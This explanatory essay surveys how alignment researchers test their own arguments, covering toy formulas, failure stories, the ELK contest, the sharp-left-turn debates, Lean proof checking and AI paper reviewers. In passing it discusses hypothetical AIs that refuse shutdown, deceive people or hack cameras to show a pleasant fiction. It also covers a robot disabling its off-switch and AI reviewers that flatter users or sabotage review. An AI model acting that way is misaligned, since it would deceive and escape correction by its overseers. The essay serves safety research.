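Readers did use small cases to find other faults. To discourage brainwashing, Harms had multiplied the power that an AI gives its user by a measure of how similar the user's values remain to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The formula involved only one person and one AI, and a reader exposed a fault in it by asking what happens when a third party is manipulating the user. If the AI did nothing, the manipulator would succeed, so an AI that protects its user loses points for changing how the user's values turn out. Harms agreed and said the problem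 was even worse, because the AI might end up manipulating the user on the third party's behalf.

Adding time to the formula revealed another problem, which Harms himself described in 2024. An AI with only one request to answer shuts down when told to. But if it has many steps ahead and the formula counts them all equally, shutting down would deprive the person of a useful servant at every later step, so the AI has a reason to refuse.

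### A ball in a basin

The case for aiming at corrigibility also relied on a picture, and restating it in abstract terms exposed a mistake. Christiano had described alignment as a broad basin, with an almost corrigible system like a ball on the slope. Because the system helps people find and fix its flaws, each fix should move it closer to the bottom, where it would be fully corrigible.

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, convinced Harms that this picture makes the process look easier than it is. Two systems can be close in the sense that they behave almost equally well, or in the sense that a small change to one produces the other, and the picture shows only one kind of distance. If neural networks can become almost corrigible but never completely so, a good network's behavior would put it near the bottom of the basin, but its developers would have to replace it with an entirely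 different kind of system to get any further.

The error here is that the term "near" changes its meaning partway through the argument. Harms used it to mean similar in behaviour when explaining why a flawed system might do little harm, but small repairs are enough only if it means similar in construction. The supposition about neural networks shows that a system can be near in one sense but not the other, though it isn't a forecast. One commenter thought developers making a large change would just need to be careful to land in the basin again, and another asked how developers could tell whether they had.

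### A story that contradicted itself

Christiano tests alignment proposals by telling stories about how they could fail. In 2021 he explained that he was looking for a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in "egregious" misalignment, where the AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes an algorithm, tells a story about how it could fail, changes the algorithm to prevent that failure, and looks for another story. He makes the algorithm more specific when he can't think of a failure, to give himself more to attack, and he makes the stories more specific when every algorithm seems doomed, to see whether they still make sense.

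He gave three examples, each of which builds on the last:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| An AI predicts videos of what its plans would lead to, and carries out the plans whose videos people like | It finds a plan that takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction |
| AI assistants help people to judge the plans | The AI knows about events that no camera shows, in a form the assistants can't get at |
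| Training looks for a model of the world that a person can understand and use to predict the videos | The model that wins has no explanation of the things people care about |

Christiano calls the third proposal imitative generalization. He hoped that someone who understood the model well enough to predict the next pixel of a video could also tell whether the camera had been hacked.

In his story of how this fails, the AI learns a model of the world as a vast collection of atoms. The videos are stored on a computer, so the AI can predict them by simulating that computer's atoms and reading off the bits. This requires all the facts about atoms, but not an explanation of which atoms make up a burglar. Adding that explanation makes the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so training leaves it out.

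Christiano left the exact penalty for complexity open, but if each extra yes-or-no detail halves a model's initial probability, an explanation with ten details makes the model 1,024 times less likely. The person ends up predicting every pixel without being able to tell whether there is a burglar.

On closer examination, Christiano realised that this couldn't happen. The computer that runs the simulation may be part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can simulate itself and everything around it atom by atom. The short version of the story included both the simulation and the computer but didn't explain how one could contain the other.

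Christiano thought a repaired version of the story could probably happen, so he went back to changing the algorithm rather than concluding that the proposal was safe. In that version, an AI that can't simulate every atom has to use shortcuts for some things, but they don't have to match human ideas. It might represent the world in terms of something smaller than the objects people talk about, or something just as simple but unfamiliar. Explaining how its terms relate to burglars would still complicate the model without improving its predictions, so training would still leave the explanation out.

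Adding detail therefore exposed a real mistake, though it turned out not to matter much. The atom-level simulation made the story easy to follow, but the argument depended only on the AI describing the world in different terms from ours. Critics could correctly object that the simulation was impossible, but this would not justify dismissing the problem.

Checking a story this way never ends, because too much is going on in the world for anyone to specify all of it. Christiano compares his stories with the awkward cases that computer scientists use to test algorithms, but a computer scientist can specify every point and line of a graph. When no contradiction turns up in a story, it may be sound, or it may still be too vague to contradict anything. The park and library instance has only four rows, so a reader can check them all.

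Many people also object that real neural networks won't do anything as tidy as simulating atoms. Christiano agrees, but he has seen no alignment proposal that works because a network is complicated, so he doubts that a proposal that fails when a network's reasoning is simple would succeed when it is messy. This defence suits his goal of finding methods that work even in the worst case, but it gives no estimate of how often the failures would occur.

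### Giving somebody else the job

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, turned his method into a game. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the aim is to train a model that answers honestly when it knows the answer, for example about whether someone has tampered with a sensor. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a case where it works badly. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the breaker could find such a case for every strategy ARC had thought of, although these cases might never come up in practice.

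ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, and planned to publish summaries of the proposals with counterexamples. In his early tests, Harms chose the queen's menu and decided how her servants would behave. The game guards against this weakness because a breaker has no reason to choose examples that make the proposal look good.

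### Two names for one thing

Harms and Christiano both made the mistake of treating two things as separate when they were the same or one was part of the other. Harms's formula has separate terms for what people want and what their actions express, and he concentrated on cases where these differ, but in ordinary use they are the same. Christiano's story has a computer and a world to simulate, but the computer is part of that world. The general argument that any agent will take more resources has a similar flaw, because one of the "other agents" may be a copy of the first.

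These cases suggest a test for readers. They can ask what happens if two letters in the notation have the same value, or whether two people or objects in a story might be one, or one might contain the other. A few cases can't establish how often this would work, but it takes only a minute and doesn't require inventing a whole scenario.

It's harder to tell how much the change of form helped. Harms returned to his formula after a year, with another researcher asking him questions, and either of those might have been enough to expose the flaw. He could also have found it without any numbers, by noticing that the two parts of the formula cancel when v and v′ are equal. Christiano was already looking for contradictions when he found one, so he might have found it anyway.

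We also know about these cases only because someone found a mistake and wrote about it. Researchers have little reason to report that they restated an argument and found no mistake, and nobody can list the mistakes that restating has failed to reveal. If Harms had stopped after the pizza example, his formula might still appear to have passed a concrete test.

One commenter suggested presenting the formula as an exercise. Readers would see the idea, the reasons for hope, the mathematics and a warning that the formula is dangerously broken, and would try to find the flaw before looking at the answer. It would then at least be possible to count the readers who missed the flaw as well as those who found it. The exercise would be easier than ordinary reviewing, because readers would know there was a flaw to find, which Harms's first readers didn't.

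## Why do alignment researchers disagree about which style to trust?

Harms found his mistake with a toy problem, and Christiano found his by adding detail to a story. Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give such exercises. Some trust a good abstraction more than any example people can invent, while others suspect that abstract arguments go unrefuted mainly because nobody has tested them on specific cases. They debated this publicly three times between 2021 and 2023.

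### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In a 2021 online chat, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far to trust two abstractions. One was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and so gets better at improving itself. The other was consequentialism, choosing actions for their results.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on the idea of recursive self-improvement. He said that powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and that AI had since made rapid progress without any system redesigning itself. He suspected that Yudkowsky was now relying too heavily on consequentialism in the same way.

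Yudkowsky replied that knowing the world is messy is useless unless you can predict how the mess will change the outcome. Ngo thought you could predict this, because mess makes a high-level abstraction apply less well. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from a mistake he made in 2008, when he was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would advance quickly. Yudkowsky had concentrated on self-improvement and missed the possibility that companies could make a lot of progress just by using thousands of chips. His claims about self-improvement might still be true of systems advanced enough to do it, and he called his argument "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter".

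Ngo pointed out that using an abstract argument to make a forecast adds a premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise is false, the forecast fails however good the rest of the argument is. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people need to learn to state such premises explicitly. They had found a hidden assumption without using a story or a calculation, but they still disagreed about whether it was true. Ngo thought another surprise in AI could easily make consequentialism less relevant. Yudkowsky expected surprises too, but asked why one should come in that particular place. He put the chance that a lucky surprise would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

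Ngo and Yudkowsky made less progress on expected utility. Ngo asked what a person's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky said he couldn't convey the concept without homework, such as working out a few dozen times how to pump money from an agent whose choices seem to violate the theory. When Ngo asked whether the theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but also got people to the Moon, which he took as a sign that the structure behind goal-seeking is simple enough to work far outside the conditions that produced it.

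A critic can't easily rebut the homework answer, because anyone who does the exercises and still disagrees may be told to do more. But the exercises are concrete cases, so Yudkowsky wasn't asking people to take the abstraction on trust. When he felt the conversation had become too general, he asked Ngo for specific ideas about how consequentialism might fail, so that he could "shoot those down specifically".

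### What would expected utility theory predict?

The last conversation in the series, between Shah and Yudkowsky, opened with summaries of this debate and comments on it. In the comments on the debate itself, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prediction about bacteria, which was the kind of prediction Ngo had been looking for.

Many bacteria can turn nutrient A into nutrient B and B back into A. If each conversion uses energy, a cell that did both at once would use energy without changing how much A or B it had. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign a value to every substance in a cell's metabolism, including its energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

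Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and each conversion uses energy worth 1. Turning A into B uses up 6 and produces 3, so the cell should suppress it. Turning B into A uses up 4 and produces 5, so the cell can run it. No set of values allows both reactions, because each would have to be worth at least 1 more than the other.

If biologists found a cell running both, Wentworth would first expect the cycle to be doing something useful that they had missed. Another commenter complained that this sounded like a way to protect the theory from counterevidence. Wentworth replied that if biologists looked for a hidden use and found none, it would be a big strike against expected utility theory. The theory can therefore be tested in cells, but the test is only indirect for AI. Natural selection works against bacteria that waste energy, and a cell that passes the test is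 little evidence of which goals a trained neural network will have, or whether it will have any.

### The sharp left turn

The next dispute stems from an argument Nate Soares of MIRI made in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point there will be a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. He usually compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having children, though humans invented birth control once they were clever enough.

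Soares then reviewed other researchers' plans and concluded that most of them didn't address this problem. One was ARC's plan to train a model to report honestly what it knows. He expected the reporting to fail just as the model's abilities began to grow rapidly.

Christiano replied that Soares's argument was too vague to evaluate. He wanted Soares to describe a particular computation an AI might run, so they could ask why it would keep working in unfamiliar situations and whether the honest reporting would keep working with it. Christiano had tried this himself with examples such as a system that searches internally for hypotheses that fit its data, or one that chooses how to think by predicting where each way of thinking would lead. He found some real problems, but none that looked fatal to his plan. He thought Soares's argument had "fatal holes in it which are hidden by its vagueness".

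Wentworth objected that Christiano's approach assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part, a summary he admitted was uncharitable. If it is the hard part, people who work only on what they can already describe will fail. He compared refusing to learn from evidence that nobody has formalized yet to claiming to have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large trial has finished. He also worried that researchers who fix only the failures they can describe will produce plans that ignore the failures nobody has thought of.

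Christiano answered that he wanted concrete examples of the difficulty and of how it makes particular approaches fail, and that "concrete" didn't mean "formalized". He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly relaying messages between two people, and a sceptic who complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The sceptic is right, but only the cryptographer is making progress. Christiano was happy to discuss a deeper pattern once several approaches had failed in similar ways. But he knew of no approach that failed only because of a sharp left turn, since existing ones fail sooner, for reasons people can already describe. The next reply in the thread accepted most of this.

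Christiano's demand is a good way to test an argument. If a difficulty defeats every plan, somebody should be able to show it defeating one. The demand is a weaker test of whether a plan is safe, because people may lack the imagination to describe how it would fail. Christiano conceded that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but nobody could use it to tell a concrete story about how, though he hadn't seen such an argument.

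### One imaginary training run

Soares did discuss a specific case with Holden Karnofsky. They chose one imaginary training run and asked whether it would produce a dangerous system. The discussion grew out of notes that Soares wrote on one of Karnofsky's drafts and later published as *Truth and advantage*. Karnofsky (2023) summarised it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares reviewed the summary.

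In this example, engineers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text. They then train it a little more, for perhaps ten episodes, to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose the example because it seemed unusually safe, and both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

Soares thought the actual model would probably be either dangerous or useless. Suppose Alice is working out what each neuron in a network does. At first the model can predict her actions from shallow patterns, such as that she finishes one neuron and starts the next. But once she has decoded them all, she has to decide what to do next, and a model with only shallow patterns might decode the first neuron again. To do what Alice would do, it needs more general habits, such as asking what the goal is, removing obstacles and keeping its options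 open.

Those habits are useful for almost any goal, so Soares expected them to carry over to new situations. He didn't expect the same of Alice's decency, partly because her behaviour gives so little evidence of it. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murdering strangers would be a bad way to achieve that.

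Karnofsky said he hadn't understood this line of thought before, and he found it much more reasonable than the arguments from coherence theorems that had played a similar role for him. The example also showed where he and Soares disagreed. Soares thinks that research at the frontier requires the kind of reflection that can change a system's goals. Karnofsky thinks a system could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. He also thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a system to avoid obviously dangerous actions.

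The exchange didn't settle who was right. Soares remained about 85% confident. Karnofsky could imagine somebody reaching 70% after much more thought, but he hadn't, and he wasn't sure that his overall estimate of the danger had changed. A later reviewer thought Karnofsky's hope depended on a conveniently flawed imitation of Alice, one good enough to do new research but not so good that it copied whatever she might do with enormous power. The reviewer doubted that an imitation could meet both conditions.

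Soares said his confidence came from playing a game against himself. One player describes a way the AI could go wrong once people are using it. The other points to something in the training data that would have corrected the fault. The first player then suggests a subtler fault, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. Soares admitted it is hard to agree on who has been more far-fetched, because the players are making everything up. One reader tried the game alone and moved slightly towards Karnofsky's view, but thought Soares's side might win with expert players. Playing both parts has the same weakness as Harms's early tests of his formula.

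The two men also looked for evidence that could change their minds. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider if AI systems trained in roughly the usual way, and still silly in some respects, became the main contributors to serious alignment papers without causing a disaster. Soares was less confident that the result would be clear, because people had often been impressed by alignment work he considered hopeless. Karnofsky couldn't think of a similar test for whether systems would learn to avoid dangerous actions. The failures Soares expects would occur only in situations very unlike training, so good behaviour in ordinary situations wouldn't be evidence against his view.

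### The case for idealized models

Yudkowsky also defends a kind of abstraction he calls unbounded analysis, which means asking how to do something with unlimited computing power. His favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no pure machine could play it, because one move doesn't follow necessarily from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly in principle, by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that calculation, and no machine beat the world champion in a match until 1997. But Shannon already understood what the task involved, which Poe had not. Yudkowsky argues that if we can't say how to do something even with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the task itself, and faster computers won't remove that confusion.

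Soares also simplifies the alignment problem, by imagining that we want an AI only to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The AI doesn't have to accept correction, and "diamond" is a far simpler idea than anything people value. He thinks we still have basically no idea how to build it, because training might produce a system that makes diamonds in familiar settings but pursues something else after the sharp left turn. If he is right, the difficulty doesn't come only from the complexity of human values. One commenter replied that the simplified problem might not be easier, because the first method that works might rely on a long process of learning what people value and not offer an easier way to make an AI pursue diamond.

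Wentworth's argument for idealized models concerns definitions that hold up when someone tries to get around them. In a 2022 essay, he imagined engineers who worry that a device's stray radio signals will leak secret data. They ensure the signals have zero correlation with the data, but an adversary recovers the data anyway. Suppose, for example, that the secret is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the signal is the square of the secret. The correlation is zero, but whenever the signal is 0, the adversary knows the secret exactly.

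Mutual information, a quantity Shannon defined, is zero only if a signal reveals nothing about a secret, so engineers who use it don't have to imagine every trick an adversary might try. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of concepts such as goals and human values, because a powerful AI system pursuing a badly defined target would find the gaps in the definition, much as an adversary would.

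This is a good reason to want such definitions, but an exact definition can still be the wrong one. Harms's measure of power was exact, and a system that maximised it would have ruined the universe. Wentworth wants to use many existing AI systems to test claims about how such systems represent the world, and also to prove that the claims extend to new kinds of system.

### Concrete about what?

Yudkowsky is interested in abstractions, but he has asked Christiano for something very concrete. In 2021 Christiano described strategic deception by an AI as an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that should be avoidable. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could yet explain how to avoid it in enough detail for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to write a skeleton of the code, and that calling the failure strange was misleading until somebody could. Another commenter pointed out that most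 possible bridge designs would fall down, yet you could make money by betting that newly built bridges will stand. Yudkowsky answered that that bet relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall.

Yudkowsky wants this much detail because he thinks every version of Christiano's approach fails, but each for a different reason. Someone defending a loosely described plan can therefore answer each objection by switching to another version. In a long critique of Christiano's work, Yudkowsky interrupted his argument to predict that the real Christiano would now say the idea was something else.

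Christiano had much the same complaint about the sharp left turn. A commenter on the 2022 thread pointed out that Christiano wants concrete problems and finds Soares and Yudkowsky vague about them, while they want concrete solutions and find him vague about those. Wentworth accepted this part of the comparison and thought it could explain why Christiano is more optimistic. Leaving out details can make a solution look more workable than it is, or a problem look harder than it is.

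Christiano didn't think the symmetry was quite right. He said ARC was trying to write down actual algorithms and find cases where they do the wrong thing, whereas he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about everything. He expected them to reply that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter, and had pushed all the difficulty into the parts he left vague. Even in code, a programmer can write a hundred exact lines and leave the hardest step to a function called "check_honesty" that nobody knows how to write.

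### Agent foundations and real systems

By 2026 the argument had reached agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories, such as theories of decision-making and learning, that apply to any agent. One critic, who had studied French philosophy at college, compared some of this work to that of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan expressed his ideas in symbols that looked like algebra, and readers could enjoy decoding them without learning anything reliable about the mind. The critic thought alignment researchers also built theories on top of theories without stating their assumptions, and suggested writing the assumptions down, ideally as axioms.

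Some commenters found the comparison confused, because it seemed to imply that the field had both too little rigour and too much formalism. One asked for examples and listed several researchers, including Christiano and Wentworth, whose work didn't fit the description.

A defender of agent foundations argued that nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that studying current systems covers only what is easy to observe, when we need methods that reach what we can't yet observe. Another commenter agreed that the experiments are impossible but distrusted any claim about all possible minds. This commenter thought we can still learn a lot from today's systems, because what developers build next depends on what they have already built. The defender replied that AI systems may invent entirely new kinds of AI, in which case today's designs could be a poor guide.

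The most useful criticism came from someone who had once given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo. The speaker argued that if theories of agent foundations apply to every agent, they should apply to the language models people already use. The speaker asked whether ChatGPT follows functional decision theory in the computation that produces each word, and whether Claude's network contains the "natural abstractions" that Wentworth expects many different learners to discover. Researchers had mostly just asked models what they would do in Newcomb's problem, the speaker complained, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. The speaker would find either answer exciting, even an explanation of why the mathematics doesn't help with real systems. Another commenter suggested starting with one of the DeepSeek models, because its design and training method are public.

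## Can proof checkers and AI reviewers find the mistakes instead?

Harms's readers missed the flaw in his formula, and hundreds of people saw at least part of *AI 2027* before anyone reported the errors in its code. Software can check some arguments more thoroughly than people do. A proof checker tests whether every step follows from what the author has stated. A language model can also check ordinary prose for any kind of fault, but its verdict isn't guaranteed to be correct.

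### What a proof checker checks

The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. In a proof checker such as Lean, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows.

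The coffee robot's choice is simple enough to write this way. As before, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − p and disabling it is worth 1 − c, where p is the risk of shutdown and c is the risk that tampering costs the robot its coffee. An author who believes that disabling the switch is always better could try to prove that 1 − p is less than 1 − c for all p and c. No proof will pass, because the claim is false when p is 0.1 and c is 0.15. The author has to add a premise:

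```
theorem robot_disables_switch (p c : ℝ) (h : c < p) :
    1 - p < 1 - c := by
  linarith
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and a premise, h, that c is smaller than p. The word "linarith" calls a routine that does simple algebra with inequalities. If the author deletes h, the proof fails, so the drawback that step 4 of the shutdown argument left out has to appear in the statement, where readers can ask whether it is realistic.

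Lean doesn't check whether the theorem's name fits what it proves, so it would accept the same proof under the name "robot_loves_humanity". Definitions can mislead in the same way. Suppose an author calls a robot "corrigible" if leaving its switch alone has at least as much expected utility as disabling it. Lean will then accept a proof that the robot is corrigible whenever c is at least as large as p. But this robot may be leaving its switch alone only because the café is about to close, and it would unscrew the switch on a day when the café stays open late.

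An unstated decision theory is a similar case. Anyone who used Lean to write out the argument about two copies sharing a computer would have to supply a formula for expected utility, which readers could look up. But Lean wouldn't warn an author who used CDT's formula out of habit that EDT has a different one. Lean also can't apply Kovařík's test of whether a model includes what the argument depends on.

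A proof checker might have caught Harms's mistake, because any attempt to prove that obedience scores highest on his formula would have failed. But he would first have had to state the claim as a theorem instead of treating it as the obvious reading of the formula.

### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a mistaken two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The blog's version allows any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the mistaken version as a well-formed statement, but the checker will reject any attempted proof of it because it is false.

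A statement that is true but weaker than the author meant is harder to catch, because a proof checker will accept its proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code proves the main theorem.

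Even when the formal statement is right, the program may have checked a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning is correct. This matters more for alignment than for most of mathematics, because people want to apply the reasoning to systems that the theorem doesn't cover.

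Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so an author can still make a particular paper clear. But alignment arguments often use ambiguous words such as "power" and "most", and an AI translating them into Lean may choose whichever meaning makes the proof work. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this kind of failure "semantic hallucination". Its tool picks out the definitions that can change what a chosen theorem means, so that people need to read only those.

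### A contradiction in Gödel's premises

Premises can also contradict each other. The logician Kurt Gödel argued for the existence of God from axioms about "positive" properties. His argument had been known since the early 1970s, but nobody noticed that the axioms were inconsistent until the program Leo-II detected it in 2013, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016).

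Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo trace the problem to a missing clause in a definition. The contradiction arises like this:

1. Gödel called a property an "essence" of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. He didn't add that the thing must have the essence itself.
2. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. It therefore implies every other property, since there can never be an exception, and so it counts as an essence of everything.
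3. A thing exists necessarily, by Gödel's definition, only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can have the impossible property, so nothing can exist necessarily.
4. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and they imply that any positive property could belong to something.

The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument includes the missing clause. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, Scott added it for cosmetic reasons, but it removes the contradiction. They have verified by computer that his conclusion follows from his axioms, though this doesn't show that the axioms are true. The mathematician Timothy Chow called the fault in Gödel's version a minor, fixable bug. Benzmüller replied on the same mailing list that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before (Benzmüller 2022, *Odifreddi*).

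A proof checker alone would not have rejected Gödel's argument, because anything follows from contradictory premises. Leo-II, an automated prover, found the fault because it searches for proofs, including proofs of a contradiction. Even then, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo needed a lot of time to understand what it had found.

Anyone who keeps adding premises to an alignment argument until Lean accepts it runs this risk. They can avoid it by giving one instance in which all the premises are true, such as p = 0.1 and c = 0.05 for the coffee robot. This proves that the premises are consistent, but not that they describe any real robot.

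### The longest proof in mathematics

Groups are the mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

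The translation exposed many errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom Math singled out 34 more serious departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, proved the theorem in a different way that avoids the faulty argument. According to a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the fault was in a 1986 proof, which relied on a general claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49).

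A team at Tsinghua University had a similar experience when it formalized four of the theorems leading to the classification. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, explains that mathematicians leave out conditions they have stated earlier and expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent. Human readers fill in the gaps and correct small slips without noticing, but a translator has to write out every condition. The team found two classic sources whose definitions clashed.

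Axiom Math's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that fit no general family. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it. If they had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list of groups would probably have been incomplete and the theorem false. Proving theorems would not expose a wrong definition of "power" in the same way, because theorems about the wrong quantity can also be true and provable.

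### Decision theory and alignment in Lean

Researchers have begun to formalize results closer to alignment, such as Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. By this theorem, two people who start with the same probabilities must later have equal estimates for an event if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

When Axiom Math's system formalized Aumann's agreement theorem, it flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved, according to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). The headline is too strong. Colleagues told Scott Kominers, an economist who worked on the project, that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it. Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* reports that the theorem now has a complete proof in Lean. The title of the accompanying paper more fairly describes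 the work as "assumption accounting".

The economics researcher Nikhil Garg has used language models to formalize 20 papers, 14 of them his own. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) found minor bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with wrong proofs. The models write the Lean code, and a person who can read Lean needs to check only a short file containing each paper's definitions and statements. Garg says errors are most common in the translation of these into Lean, which Lean can't check. People may not check it either. *Applied Modeling Lib*, which has grown to 38 papers and has a section on "alignment axioms", lists how many translated statements a human has reviewed. It lists six statements for Gale and Shapley's famous 1962 paper on stable marriages, none of them reviewed.

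Two other projects deal with agents directly. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem in Lean and describes the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The proof makes the axioms explicit, but it doesn't show that AI systems will satisfy Completeness, which Thornley doubts. The project also defines alignment as a formal relation between an agent's preferences and human values, but Lean can't check whether that relation is what people want from an AI.

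*Lean-Verified Handshake* is about AI agents that play a stag hunt without being able to read each other's code. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is risky. Each agent declares whether it will cooperate, and a "wrapper" program makes the declarations binding. The Lean proof shows that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection, and is sometimes better. The proof assumes a trusted source that reports the declarations truthfully. This assumption is a named premise in the proof, so a critic can attack it, whereas a prose argument could leave it implicit in a word like "binding".

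### Language models and believable conclusions

Most alignment arguments are not written in Lean, but a language model can review them as they stand. It may, however, share human readers' weaknesses. In 2024 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues published tests of several language models on syllogisms, Wason's card task and simple inferences. The models reasoned better when the content was believable and fitted the logic. Like people, they tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

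Those models are several generations old. SemEval, an annual series of language technology competitions, included a task on this problem in 2026. Systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether their conclusions were plausible, and the scoring penalised systems whose accuracy depended on plausibility. Average accuracy can hide this dependence. A system that scores 100% when plausibility and validity agree and 80% when they conflict averages 90% on an even mix, but all its mistakes are in the cases where a reader is most likely to make them too.

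In Evans, Barston and Pollard's experiments, people judged about 43% of the conflicting arguments correctly. A model could do far better and still not notice that the shutdown argument leaves out a premise.

### Finding errors in research papers

Published papers are a more realistic test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), by Guijin Son and colleagues, tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among these errors. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

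Later that year Federico Bianchi and colleagues, in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from the newer GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

The gap between 6.1% and 83.2% is partly due to the two teams counting hits differently. Son's team counted only errors already on their list, so a real mistake that nobody had reported would have looked like a false alarm. Bianchi's team counted any objective mistake, including small slips in formulas and tables, and most of what they found was fairly minor. The 83.2% also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

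Neither study looked for omissions, the kind of fault that matters most in alignment arguments. Unlike a wrong sign in a formula, a missing downside isn't on the page for a reviewer to check. Garg also points out that a model can find an error in a mathematical argument, but its failure to find one isn't enough evidence that there are none.

A critic can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for a counterexample instead of a verdict, since people can check a small counterexample regardless of its source.

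### Arguments that nobody can test

Joe Carlsmith thinks some alignment research will be especially hard for AI to take over, because people have no strong way to judge the results. He separates research that improves a measurable score, research that resembles ordinary science, and "conceptual" research such as philosophy and forecasting. Scientists can run another experiment, and mathematicians can check a proof. Carlsmith writes that people think and argue about conceptual research but never get to see the answer. Our record of judging it seems weak to him, because disagreements last far longer in philosophy and politics than in the sciences.

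Much of the alignment literature is conceptual in this sense, including threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can yet test. An AI reviewer could flatter its users by approving arguments they already like. A scheming reviewer could sabotage the review, and people would have trouble noticing.

The best reply is that we can test the reviewers even when we can't test the arguments. Carlsmith himself argues that if AI systems could do experimental alignment research as well as top human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging difficult work, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides. They could also study what goes on inside a reviewing model to find out whether it is trying to mislead people. He adds that the first goal is work as good as the best humans produce, which is much easier to judge than work far beyond that level. Some conceptual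 questions also become testable later, as questions about deception by AI systems have.

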